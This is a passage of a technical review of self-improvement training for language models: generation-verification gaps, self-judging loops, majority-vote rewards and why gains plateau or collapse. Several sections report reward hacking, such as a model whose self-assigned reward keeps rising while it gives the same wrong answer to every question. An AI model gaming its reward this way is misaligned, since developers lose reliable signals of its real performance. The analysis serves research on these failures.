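The 4B model's verdicts produced a gain of 9.7 points, compared with 15.6 from true labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the verdicts' value, because the middle column shows the best of four settings for the size of the majority, and a developer needs correct answers to identify that setting. With the other three settings, the 1B model got worse. As the argument describes, the training raised the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first attempt but hardly changed the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts.

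Newer models seem to gain less from a separate round of judging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured nearly the same quantity for 37 models on nine tests. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from checking their own answers, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length before they answer, gained almost nothing.

The researchers suspect that these models already check their work while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of the outputs from the older families. If so, the models can still judge answers, but they already do it while generating them, so a separate check adds little. Reasoning training also made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. So even though the relative gap grows with pretraining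 compute, that trend is a poor guide to how much a current reasoning model would gain from a separate check.

### Why an easy check can be hard for a model

A 4-by-4 Sudoku solution is correct if every row, column and quadrant contains the digits 1 to 4 and the starting digits are unchanged. A short program can check this without error. The near-zero gaps mean that most of the models accepted right and wrong grids at about the same rate.

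Complexity theory describes how the work of solving puzzles and the work of checking solutions grow as the puzzles get larger, but it can't establish whether a particular model can do the checking. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku grids, though they present this as a guess made after seeing the results.

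In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an answer hard to judge. They used 15 models as both generators and judges on problems with known answers. The judges rejected more of the correct answers on harder problems. A likely reason is that a judge often solves the problem itself, and rejects a correct answer if it makes a mistake.

The judges' ability to catch wrong answers depended mainly on which model wrote them, because stronger generators made mistakes that were harder to spot. Song and colleagues saw the same effect when they paired different models. With the same judge, the gap between judging and generating shrank as the generator got stronger. This is one reason to expect the gap to shrink over several rounds of training.

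Judging also draws on the same knowledge as answering. *Do Before You Judge*, a 2025 paper, reports that models judge more reliably on questions they can answer correctly. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems than on tests of specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

Models that write better responses also tend to judge responses better, even on tasks without a single correct answer. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses to user requests and again by the quality of their judgments, with GPT-4o as the standard for both. The rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on another. These figures exclude more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the researchers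 swapped the order of the responses. The correlations suggest that a model that writes poorly will rarely be an excellent judge, but they don't show that any single model judges better than it writes.

Some forms of judging also require generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models are better at judging a given answer than at listing all the acceptable answers. A loop in which the model writes its own grading rubric relies on the ability to list them. The paper also discusses a case from software testing where judging, usually the easier task, was harder than producing. Models wrote correct statements of what a program should do more reliably than they could tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

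### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that researchers have used one name for at least three phenomena. In a *computational* gap, finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as with Sudoku. In a *factual* gap, a model recognizes a fact that it can't recall. In an *aesthetic* gap, a model can tell that a piece of writing is better than anything it could write. Researchers can check the model's judgments against the truth in the first two cases, but there is no objective standard for aesthetic judgments.

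Davidson and colleagues found a clear gap between judging and producing factual answers, although the near-zero trivia results suggest that the gap is negligible. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact. The training text contained no questions. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right.

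Every model learned to verify cures before it learned to generate them. For a while, a model could tell right cures from wrong ones well above the 50% expected from guessing, but could almost never name the right cure itself. Generation then caught up in most of the models. When the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts, the gap between verification and generation reopened, because generation accuracy collapsed while verification accuracy declined slowly and leveled off.

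After a fact changed, the models were worse at judging answers than at producing them. The researchers replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old one and the new one, because nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A judge in this state systematically fails to filter out the occasional outdated answer.

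GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of the same problem. When asked whether a song had held a certain chart position in a given week, they were less likely to reject the song that held it the week before or after than to reject a random song from the top ten.

GPT-5.4 also showed a large factual gap on basketball scores. For games from around 2013, it gave the correct final score 50% of the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. With these figures (p = 0.5, a = 0.8, b = 0.12), the formula gives a gap of 37 points, far from the gaps Song and colleagues found on trivia.

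That calculation assumes that the model would reject its own wrong scores as readily as the ones the researchers supplied, which is unlikely. A model produces a wrong score because it assigns that score a high probability, which probably also makes it more likely to accept the score when asked. The calculation also assumes that the model gives a mixture of right and wrong scores for every question. If it gives the same wrong score on every attempt, the right one is never among the candidates, even if the model would have recognized it.

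Both findings can therefore be correct. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested how well models verify answers they didn't produce, as when a user asks whether something is true. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, as happens in a labeling loop. A model can be good at verifying outside answers and still gain almost nothing from judging its own.

The studies also used different judging methods. On trivia, the earlier study used only the probability of a one-word verdict, while the later one let the models reason first and asked each question in both positive and negative form. More careful judging might have revealed a larger gap.

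Another explanation, from Davidson and colleagues, is that a factual gap exists only while a model has seen a fact a moderate number of times, and the earlier models may have been past that stage. With accuracies of 6% to 46%, those models hadn't learned most of the facts, but they may have known some thoroughly and others not at all, which would leave few in between. The 2026 study defines a version of its measure for answers the model generates itself, but doesn't test whether selecting among several such answers improves a model. It remains unclear how much of the factual gap a labeling loop can use.

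### Preference and safety labels

A single preference label can involve all three kinds of gap. To choose between two answers to a programming question, a judge may have to consider whether the code works, whether the claims about the software are true and which explanation is clearer. A gap is most plausible for faults visible in the answer, such as a missed instruction or an arithmetic error, and least plausible for claims about facts the model never learned.

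*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters picked out better pieces of creative writing than they produced on a single attempt. The gap was larger for the larger model, and it grew for both models with the number of drafts to choose from. Training the models on their own verdicts then improved their writing. By contrast, Lu and colleagues measured tiny gains for Qwen3 on problems with known answers. Perhaps comparing finished drafts gives a model something it can't get from checking a single draft while writing it.

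However, the quality scores in the writing experiment came from a stronger AI model, such as GPT-5.2. If both models favor the same clichés, a preference for them counts as good judgment.

Human ratings provide a more independent standard, and a model judge's scores don't always match them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores with those of human raters. The correlation was 0.63 for responses written by people and zero for responses written by a model. This appears to be partly because the judge consistently gave the model-written responses the maximum score, while the human scores were also high and varied little. Adding examples to the judge's prompt raised the correlation on model-written responses to 0.66. Developers need to test the judge on model-written answers because those are what it will score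 in a labeling loop.

Repeating the judgment won't reveal this kind of failure, because a judge that gives everything top marks is perfectly consistent. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a clear difference between how well judges agreed with themselves and how well they agreed with people.

Researchers can also train a model on the labels and ask people whether its answers improved. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) did this for summaries and dialogue. In the summary task, when the AI labeler was the same size as the model being trained, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 68% of the time. The trained models tended to write longer responses, which may have influenced the raters.

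In a dialogue task that tested for harmful responses, 88% of responses were harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the original model. AI labels can evidently carry useful information about harm. But the comparison using a labeler the same size as the trained model covered only summaries, so the harmlessness result doesn't show that a model can improve by training on its own labels.

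Gains shrink when the training questions have no checkable answers. Qi and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B on its own verdicts about reasoning problems that included proofs and open-ended science questions. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another, and fell slightly on a third. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the shortfall came from bad verdicts and how much from the difference between the training problems and the tests.

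Safety labels probably vary as other preference labels do. A model can judge from the text whether an answer insults the user by applying a written principle, as in the method of Bai and colleagues. But judging whether instructions for making a poison would work, or whether a program contains a hidden flaw, may take as much expertise as writing the instructions or the program. None of the experiments above measured a gap for labels of this second kind. To estimate one, developers could have experts grade a few hundred of the model's own answers and compare how often the model accepts the good ones with how often it accepts the bad ones.

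## Why the gains stop after a few rounds

A labeling loop can stop improving even if nothing goes wrong with the judge. In each round, the judge filters out the wrong answers it can detect, and the model trained on the rest makes fewer mistakes of that kind. The remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the judge accepts, so its verdicts become less useful for identifying correct answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 40% of its attempts, makes a subtle mistake on 15%, and makes an obvious mistake on the other 45%. The judge accepts every correct answer, every answer with a subtle mistake, and one in three answers with an obvious mistake. Each round trains the model to reproduce the mix of accepted answers exactly.

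| Round | Correct answers | Subtle mistakes | Obvious mistakes | Share of wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 50% | +17.1 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 67% | +9.5 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 83% | +3.9 |
| 4 | 70.6% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 93% | +1.4 |
| 5 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 1.0% | 98% | +0.5 |

The judge's detection rate for each kind of mistake stays the same in every round, yet by round 5 it accepts almost every wrong answer because most of those left are subtle. Selection removes the other mistakes but never changes the ratio of correct answers to subtle mistakes (40 to 15), so subtle mistakes nearly double as a share of all answers and accuracy can't rise above 72.7%.

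With a perfect judge, the training signal would run out even sooner. After one round, the model would always be right on any question where it had produced at least one correct answer and would still fail on the others, so the judge would have no differences in correctness left to pick out among its answers to the same question.

### The gap over several rounds

Song and colleagues ran such a loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In each round, a model wrote answers, reasoned about whether each was right, and trained on the ones it accepted. The gap started between 1.8 and 4.1 points and fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The larger models took about as long as the smaller ones. The gap also closed on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

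When the 7B model judged answers by the probability of the word "Correct" instead of writing a verdict, the gap almost vanished after one round. This method pushed accuracy on individual questions toward 0% or 100% in one step, whereas written verdicts raised it slightly on most questions.

Gains also shrank on the logic puzzles of Qi and colleagues. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third. The third-round gain is doubtful, because it appeared with only one of the four majority settings, and accuracy fell in that round with the other three.

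When the researchers used true labels instead of the model's verdicts in the third round, accuracy rose to 52.6%. The plateau therefore came from the model's labels, not from a limit on what a 4B model can learn from these puzzles.

### A model of the approach to a ceiling

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes equations for the whole course of such a loop. The equations track the model's *uncertainty*, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to an answer. Lower uncertainty stands for greater ability.

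The solver's uncertainty, Uₛ, is measured on one randomly sampled answer per question. The verifier's uncertainty, Uᵥ, is measured on a selected answer. To select it, the model writes 16 answers, scores them and discards those with low scores, and the researchers keep the one with the lowest uncertainty for its length. The model then trains on the selected answers. If G = Uₛ − Uᵥ is the difference between the two, the equations are:

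dUₛ/dt = −α · (kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β · (kG − b)

Here t counts passes through the training questions, each of which corresponds roughly to a round. The constants α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, with α larger than β. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The constants k and b describe how strongly the gap drives improvement, which stops when G has fallen to b/k. The solution is an exponential approach to a ceiling:

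G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α−β)t)

Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − α/(α−β) · (G₀ − b/k)

The ceiling depends on the solver's initial uncertainty, the size of the initial gap G₀, how much of the gap is unusable (b/k), and how quickly the verifier improves relative to the solver. Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 100 and the verifier's at 80, with b = 0. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver's uncertainty falls to 80, where the verifier started. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, they meet at 60. An improving verifier therefore raises the ceiling, but does not remove it as long as the verifier improves more slowly than the solver.

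Sun and colleagues assumed these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics rather than deriving them from how networks learn. They tested the equations by training several small models for ten passes. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty on both GSM8K and MATH, and they also fitted the other models well. These fits are fairly weak support for the equations, since many processes that improve quickly and then level off look exponential over ten passes.

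The equations also describe uncertainty, which isn't the same as accuracy. Training directly lowers the uncertainty of the selected answers, even if they are wrong. In most experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. But on MATH, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini became less accurate after several passes while their uncertainty kept falling. The researchers suspect that the models had selected wrong answers they were confident in. A curve that approaches its limit smoothly can therefore hide compounding errors.

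They then replaced a limited number of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. The last column averages the results of three schedules, which introduced these answers in the first pass, in the eighth pass, or evenly across all passes.

| Accuracy on the training questions | Before training | Own answers only | With some DeepSeek-V3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
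| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The outside answers raised the accuracy at which the models stopped improving on MATH but not on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3's own accuracy was 91.2%, only slightly above what the small models reached alone. The theory predicts that timing hardly matters, because the approximate solution includes only the total amount of outside data, not when it is added. Consistent with this, the three schedules finished within 2.2 points of one another in every case. But for Llama on MATH, introducing the outside answers in the eighth pass instead of the first cut their benefit by about half, from 4.3 points to 2.1.

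### Losing rare correct answers

Average accuracy can level off while a model loses the ability to solve some problems at all. Researchers detect this with *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with a large k it measures the share of questions the model can solve in many attempts.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly on 60% of its attempts and another on 5%. Its pass@1 across the two is 32.5%. With 32 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first question and has an 81% chance of solving the second, so its pass@32 is about 90%. If training raises its accuracy to 95% on the first question and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 47.5% but pass@32 falls to 50%.

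Song and colleagues found that the 7B model's pass@k rose with each round for small k and fell for large k. They think that on some questions the model seldom produced the correct answer, failed to recognize it when it did, and so settled on a wrong one. Once a correct answer has disappeared from the samples, even a better judge can't select it in a later round.

In a test of this explanation, pass@k no longer fell for large k when gold labels replaced the model's verdicts, but it still fell with the 72B model as judge. Repeated training on a model's own answers therefore doesn't have to reduce their variety, but it still can with a much stronger judge if that judge accepts some wrong answers.

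The size of the loss varies. Sun and colleagues found only a slight fall at large k, and pass@32 hardly changed in Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiment. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that solutions became less varied over repeated training on GSM8K, and that models concentrated on easier problems instead of getting better at hard ones. Two of its three training methods lowered accuracy on algebra problems from MATH, while the third, repeated DPO, raised it.

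Some of the narrowing may come from ordinary sampling and training settings. If a model trains once on an unfiltered sample of its own answers, the expected change is zero, because the sample already follows the model's own probabilities. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that loops usually depart from this by excluding the least likely words when sampling and by training on each answer more than once. With these practices, a model's answers became steadily more predictable. Without them, the answers' entropy, a measure of unpredictability, went from 0.292 to 0.296 over four rounds.

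Song and colleagues also excluded unlikely words, which may have contributed to their result. The gold-label run doesn't rule this out, since correct labels would have favored rare correct answers and could have offset the effect of excluding unlikely words. Exact sampling alone wouldn't preserve variety in a labeling loop, because a judge that rejects some answers also changes the probabilities by design.

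### When the chosen and rejected answers become alike

Less varied answers cause another problem for loops that train on preference pairs. In Yuan and colleagues' method, both answers in a pair come from the current model. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, so the two answers differ less and the next model has less to learn from.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and rejected answers over four rounds of a self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, and the average difference between chosen and rejected shrank by a factor of nine. Llama's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

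Their explanation starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the model:

gradient = −β · (1 − σ(r)) · ( ∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l) )

Here r is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, and ∇ marks the direction to adjust the network to make an answer more likely. The first bracket is the pair's weight, which starts every round at one half. The second bracket raises the probability of the winning answer w and lowers that of the losing answer l. If the two answers are nearly the same, these adjustments nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the second bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the internal representations of w and l, so it goes to zero as the representations converge, provided the constant stays bounded.

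This can happen even if the judge orders every pair correctly. In practice, the labels probably get worse too, because a judge is more likely to misorder two answers that are nearly equal.

Their remedy takes the two answers from models at different stages of training. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's own highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. The researchers then train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and have it write seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces that answer. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs.

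The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to those of an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user requests. Before the loop, the rate was 6.0%. The full method ran for only two rounds because each round takes about twice as much computation.

| Round | Self-rewarding | With old rejected answers | With old rejected and future chosen answers | Training on the top-scoring answers only |
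|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 19.7% | 29.4% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 27.2% | – | 7.0% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 29.1% | – | 5.6% |

The old rejected answers alone raised the model's score to 29.1%, nearly as high as the full method, so restoring the contrast accounts for most of the final gain. Longer answers explain part of that gain, but the full method still led by 27.9% to 19.9% after correcting for length. With Llama 3.1 70B, its lead in the uncorrected score was less than one point.

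Ordinary self-rewarding was still improving on this test in the fourth round, so the fading contrast had slowed the loop but not stopped it. On a second test, Arena-Hard, its score fell from 9.4 to 8.8, a drop within the margin of error.

### Declines and longer runs

Performance can plateau, meaning further rounds use computation but leave the model about as good as it was, or decline, meaning further rounds make it worse. The last column of the table shows a decline. Fine-tuning on the top-scoring answers helped for two rounds, but by the fourth the model was slightly worse than before the first round.

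Larger declines have occurred when models also write their own problems. In R-Zero, a "challenger" model writes problems and a "solver" trains on them, using its own most common answer to each as the label. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the average math score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A version that kept the problems more varied improved in every round and reached 52.6. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes such collapses to problem-writing models that drift toward trivial or unsolvable tasks. If so, poor problems contribute to the declines along with wrong labels.

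In other experiments from 2026, models kept improving for much longer. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a challenger, a solver and a separate judge together. Over ten rounds, the solver's average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. In the same comparison, R-Zero and a similar method peaked after two rounds. When the researchers froze the judge, the solver kept pace with the full version for about three rounds and then leveled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on the checkable tests and 4.4 points lower on the open-ended tasks. This fits the explanation that a solver stops improving when it reaches the limit of what its judge can distinguish.

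The researchers labeled the judge's training pairs using two assumptions instead of the judge's own verdicts. They assumed that the solver's answer was better than the challenger's, and that an answer assembled from solved subproblems was better than one written in a single attempt. When they checked the pairs with Claude Opus 4.8, its judgments matched the first assumption for 88% of pairs at the start and about 66% later, as the problems got harder. Agreement with the second rose from 21% in the first round to between 70% and 80%. The loop thus improved even while most labels based on the second assumption appeared to be wrong.

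The judge started as an existing reward model, so the loop drew on outside preference training from the start. The rounds were also short, with only 15 solver training steps each. Ten such rounds may involve less training than two or three in another experiment, so the number of rounds is a poor basis for comparing studies.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a long run, with more than 6 billion generated tokens and over 230 passes through a fixed set of hard target problems. One model wrote practice problems, solved them and judged their quality. When the researchers froze the problem-writer, the solver soon learned all it could from the practice problems. The solver's answers also had to stay varied, because if they were nearly the same every time, the problem-writer got no signal about which problems were useful.

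## Using a model's own agreement or confidence as the label

Some models label their own training data without a separate judging step. The model either answers a question several times and uses its most common answer as the label, or scores an answer by the probability it gives that answer. R-Zero, whose solver got worse after the third round, uses the most common answer. These methods assume that a model is more often right when its attempts agree or when it is confident.

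### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat, Tajwar and Salakhutdinov (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied a majority-vote loop that they call Self-Rewarded Training, or SRT. One training step works as follows:

1. The researchers take a batch of questions without answers.
2. The current model writes several solutions to each question, sampled with some randomness.
3. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one.
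4. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.
6. The updated model answers the next batch.

If a model gives the answers 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9 to the same question, the label is 12, and the three solutions that reach it get the reward, however bad their reasoning. Each training step is a very short round of self-labeling, and a run has hundreds of them. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), another 2025 method, applies the same procedure to the unlabeled questions the model will be tested on.

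### An example with three votes

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one with probability p on each attempt. It votes three times. The majority is right if all three votes are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Suppose also that training makes the model's next answers exactly as accurate as these majority labels. Then:

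new p = 3p² − 2p³

change in p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The change is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. In this example, 70% of the questions start at p = 0.7 and the other 30% at p = 0.3. The last column gives the average reward, the share of votes that agree with the majority.

| Rounds completed | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Average accuracy | Average reward |
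|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 58.0% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 61.4% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 68.4% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 69.8% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 100.0% |

The labels' overall error rate falls from 38.6% in the first round to 30%, so the loop reduces errors overall. But in the second group, the same rule raises the error rate from 78.4% to 100%. The model ends up giving the wrong answer to those questions every time, so further voting can't detect the errors. If 70% of the questions had started at p = 0.3 instead, average accuracy would have fallen from 42% to 30%.

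The ceiling of 70% is the share of questions on which the model was right more often than wrong at the start. A majority vote over enough of the original model's answers would already have scored 70%. Training lets the model reach that score with a single answer per question.

Taking more votes makes the labels more predictable, but it doesn't correct them when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error: the model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample of votes may miss that answer. For questions with two possible answers, the chance of missing it with m votes is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where p is the probability that a single vote is right. With 65 votes, the label is right more than 99% of the time at p = 0.7 and wrong more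 than 99% of the time at p = 0.3. With only three votes at p = 0.3, the label is still right 21.6% of the time.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions on which the model's majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. Majority-vote labels are therefore least reliable on hard questions, where a developer would most like help.

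### Which answer wins

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for confidence corrects its mistakes or only makes it surer of its answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding confident solutions. On 22 of them, the model became more confident but its default answer stayed right or stayed wrong, while on the other three its default answer switched between right and wrong.

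When two answers start out nearly equal, chance can decide between them. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by majority vote on multiple-choice questions with ten options. They counted a question as decided when one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other option later overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions.

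In the simplest version of their theory, which treats the options as separate, the chance that the second most likely option wins is:

P(runner-up wins) = 1 − Φ( gap / (s · √η) )

The gap is the difference in log-probability between the two leading options before training. The step size η sets how far each update moves the model, s measures the accumulated randomness of the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The runner-up wins 16% of the time if the gap equals s√η, and 31% of the time if the gap is half that. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win because the model draws more votes before it settles.

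Switching from the leading option to the runner-up would have corrected the answer on 113 of the 500 questions that Hwang and colleagues selected for their smaller Qwen model. But the votes contain no information about which questions those were.

In a real network, updates to the trailing options also shift the gap between the two leading ones, so the simple formula fits badly. A version that includes these side effects, measured before training, predicted the winners better than a statistical model the researchers fitted to the outcomes afterwards. This version covers only single-letter answers, and its probabilities were too extreme for some models and not extreme enough for another.

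### Early gains and collapse

Shafayat and colleagues used SRT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. On two datasets, it nearly matched the same model trained on correct answers. It also became better at producing labels for later steps, like the first group in the three-vote example.

On a third, harder dataset, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model eventually gave the same final answer to every question, while the reward it assigned itself kept rising.

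*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) recorded a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Majority-vote training led the model to answer "1" to almost every question. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The correct answer was 1 for about 2.4% of the questions, so a model that always answered "1" would have about the same accuracy.

The three-vote example can't produce this outcome, because it treats each question separately and a wrong answer to one never spreads to another. It does show why the reward doesn't prevent it, since the average reward reaches 100% whether the unanimous answers are right or wrong. A model that answers "1" to every question also earns the maximum reward.

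Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a complete collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The share of votes for the most common answer rose much faster when the majority answer was used as the label than when the correct answer was, but accuracy did not rise with it.

### Why the number of questions matters

He et al. found that small training sets prevented collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while the answers got worse. In three repetitions, the model always collapsed with 512 problems and never with 32.

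Training on a small set of problems with mostly wrong labels did not make the model collapse. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and after 100 steps every label was wrong. Accuracy on two separate tests still improved. The researchers suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems with small, local changes, while thousands of problems push it to change its general behavior. After 600 steps on 512 problems, the model's output probabilities had changed about twice as much from their starting values as they had after training on 32 problems.

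Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation. In his simplified model, N questions each have two possible answers, "+" and "−". Each question has its own parameter, and all of them also depend on one shared parameter, such as a general bias toward a particular answer. If zᵢ is the log-odds that the model answers "+" to question i, then with three votes:

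dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · average of F over all questions

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the probability of "+", η is the step size, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and F is the expression for the change in p from the three-vote example. The first term makes the model more confident in its current answer to each question, and the second pushes it toward giving the same answer to every question.

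If the model favors "+" on half of the questions and "−" equally strongly on the rest, the second term is zero. But chance differences between votes soon upset this balance. The resulting push grows as long as the model has no strong preference, which for three votes means that p is between about 21% and 79%. Both groups in the earlier example start inside this range.

Adding questions weakens the first term, because each question gets a smaller share of the training, but it doesn't weaken the second. The model therefore stays undecided for longer and the shared push has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse becomes likely above roughly this number of questions:

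N ≈ 2.6 / ( λ² · ln(0.096 / F₀) )

F₀ is F at the model's initial confidence in its preferred answers, and 0.096 is F's maximum. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 500 questions if the model starts at 62% confidence and about 1,900 if it starts at 70%. If starting confidence is above 79%, the simplified model never collapses. Doubling λ divides the thresholds by four.

Ding tested the explanation on a small network that compared sums of digits. A version without any shared push toward one answer never collapsed, but it began to collapse when he added the push back. This is good evidence that the push causes collapse, at least in a network of this size. Forecasts made from the initial network ranked risky runs above safe ones fairly well, but they predicted whether a run would collapse no more accurately than always guessing that it would.

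### Predicting and delaying a collapse

The starting model strongly affects how long majority-vote training can run before it collapses. In one comparison, He and colleagues measured reward accuracy, the share of the loop's rewards that match those the correct answers would give. It fell almost to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 80% for a version already trained on reasoning examples. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a version trained to follow instructions lasted longer before it also collapsed. In both families, the base model began with less predictable outputs than the further-trained version, which fits Ding's account that models without a strongly favored answer are more vulnerable.

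He et al. turned this into a test called the *Model Collapse Step*, the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up failure, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning that uses correct answers. The researchers say the test needs no correct answers, but computing reward accuracy as they define it requires them.

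They also varied the sampling temperature, the number of votes, the batch size and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. With the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues tried ways to avoid or delay reward hacking. A labeled sample of 1% of the DAPO data was enough to identify a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented reward hacking over three passes through the data. They could identify these problems without correct answers by choosing the ones on which the model's votes agreed most.

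The third method computed all the labels once, with the original model, so changes to the model during training could not affect them. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with SRT. A model trained on fixed labels can still learn the original model's mistakes, but the labels don't change to reward mistakes it develops during training.

In Ding's network, rewarding the model for varying its answers across questions prevented it from giving one answer to everything. But accuracy still fell to chance, because the model settled into another pattern that was balanced between the two answers and unrelated to the task.

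The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from a model's votes and intervenes before a wrong answer becomes the majority. According to the survey, rewards in such methods still depend on the model's own distribution of answers.

### When training on one question corrects another

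Connections between questions can also help. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points to a TTRL result that the three-vote example can't explain. A majority vote over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.4% on 500 math problems before training and 85.2% after, so the model had done more than learn to give its original majority answers on the first attempt.

They base their explanation on the fact that each update combines the gradients of many questions. They found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect by itself, and the effect of the wrong labels in a batch depends on whether they push the model in the same direction.

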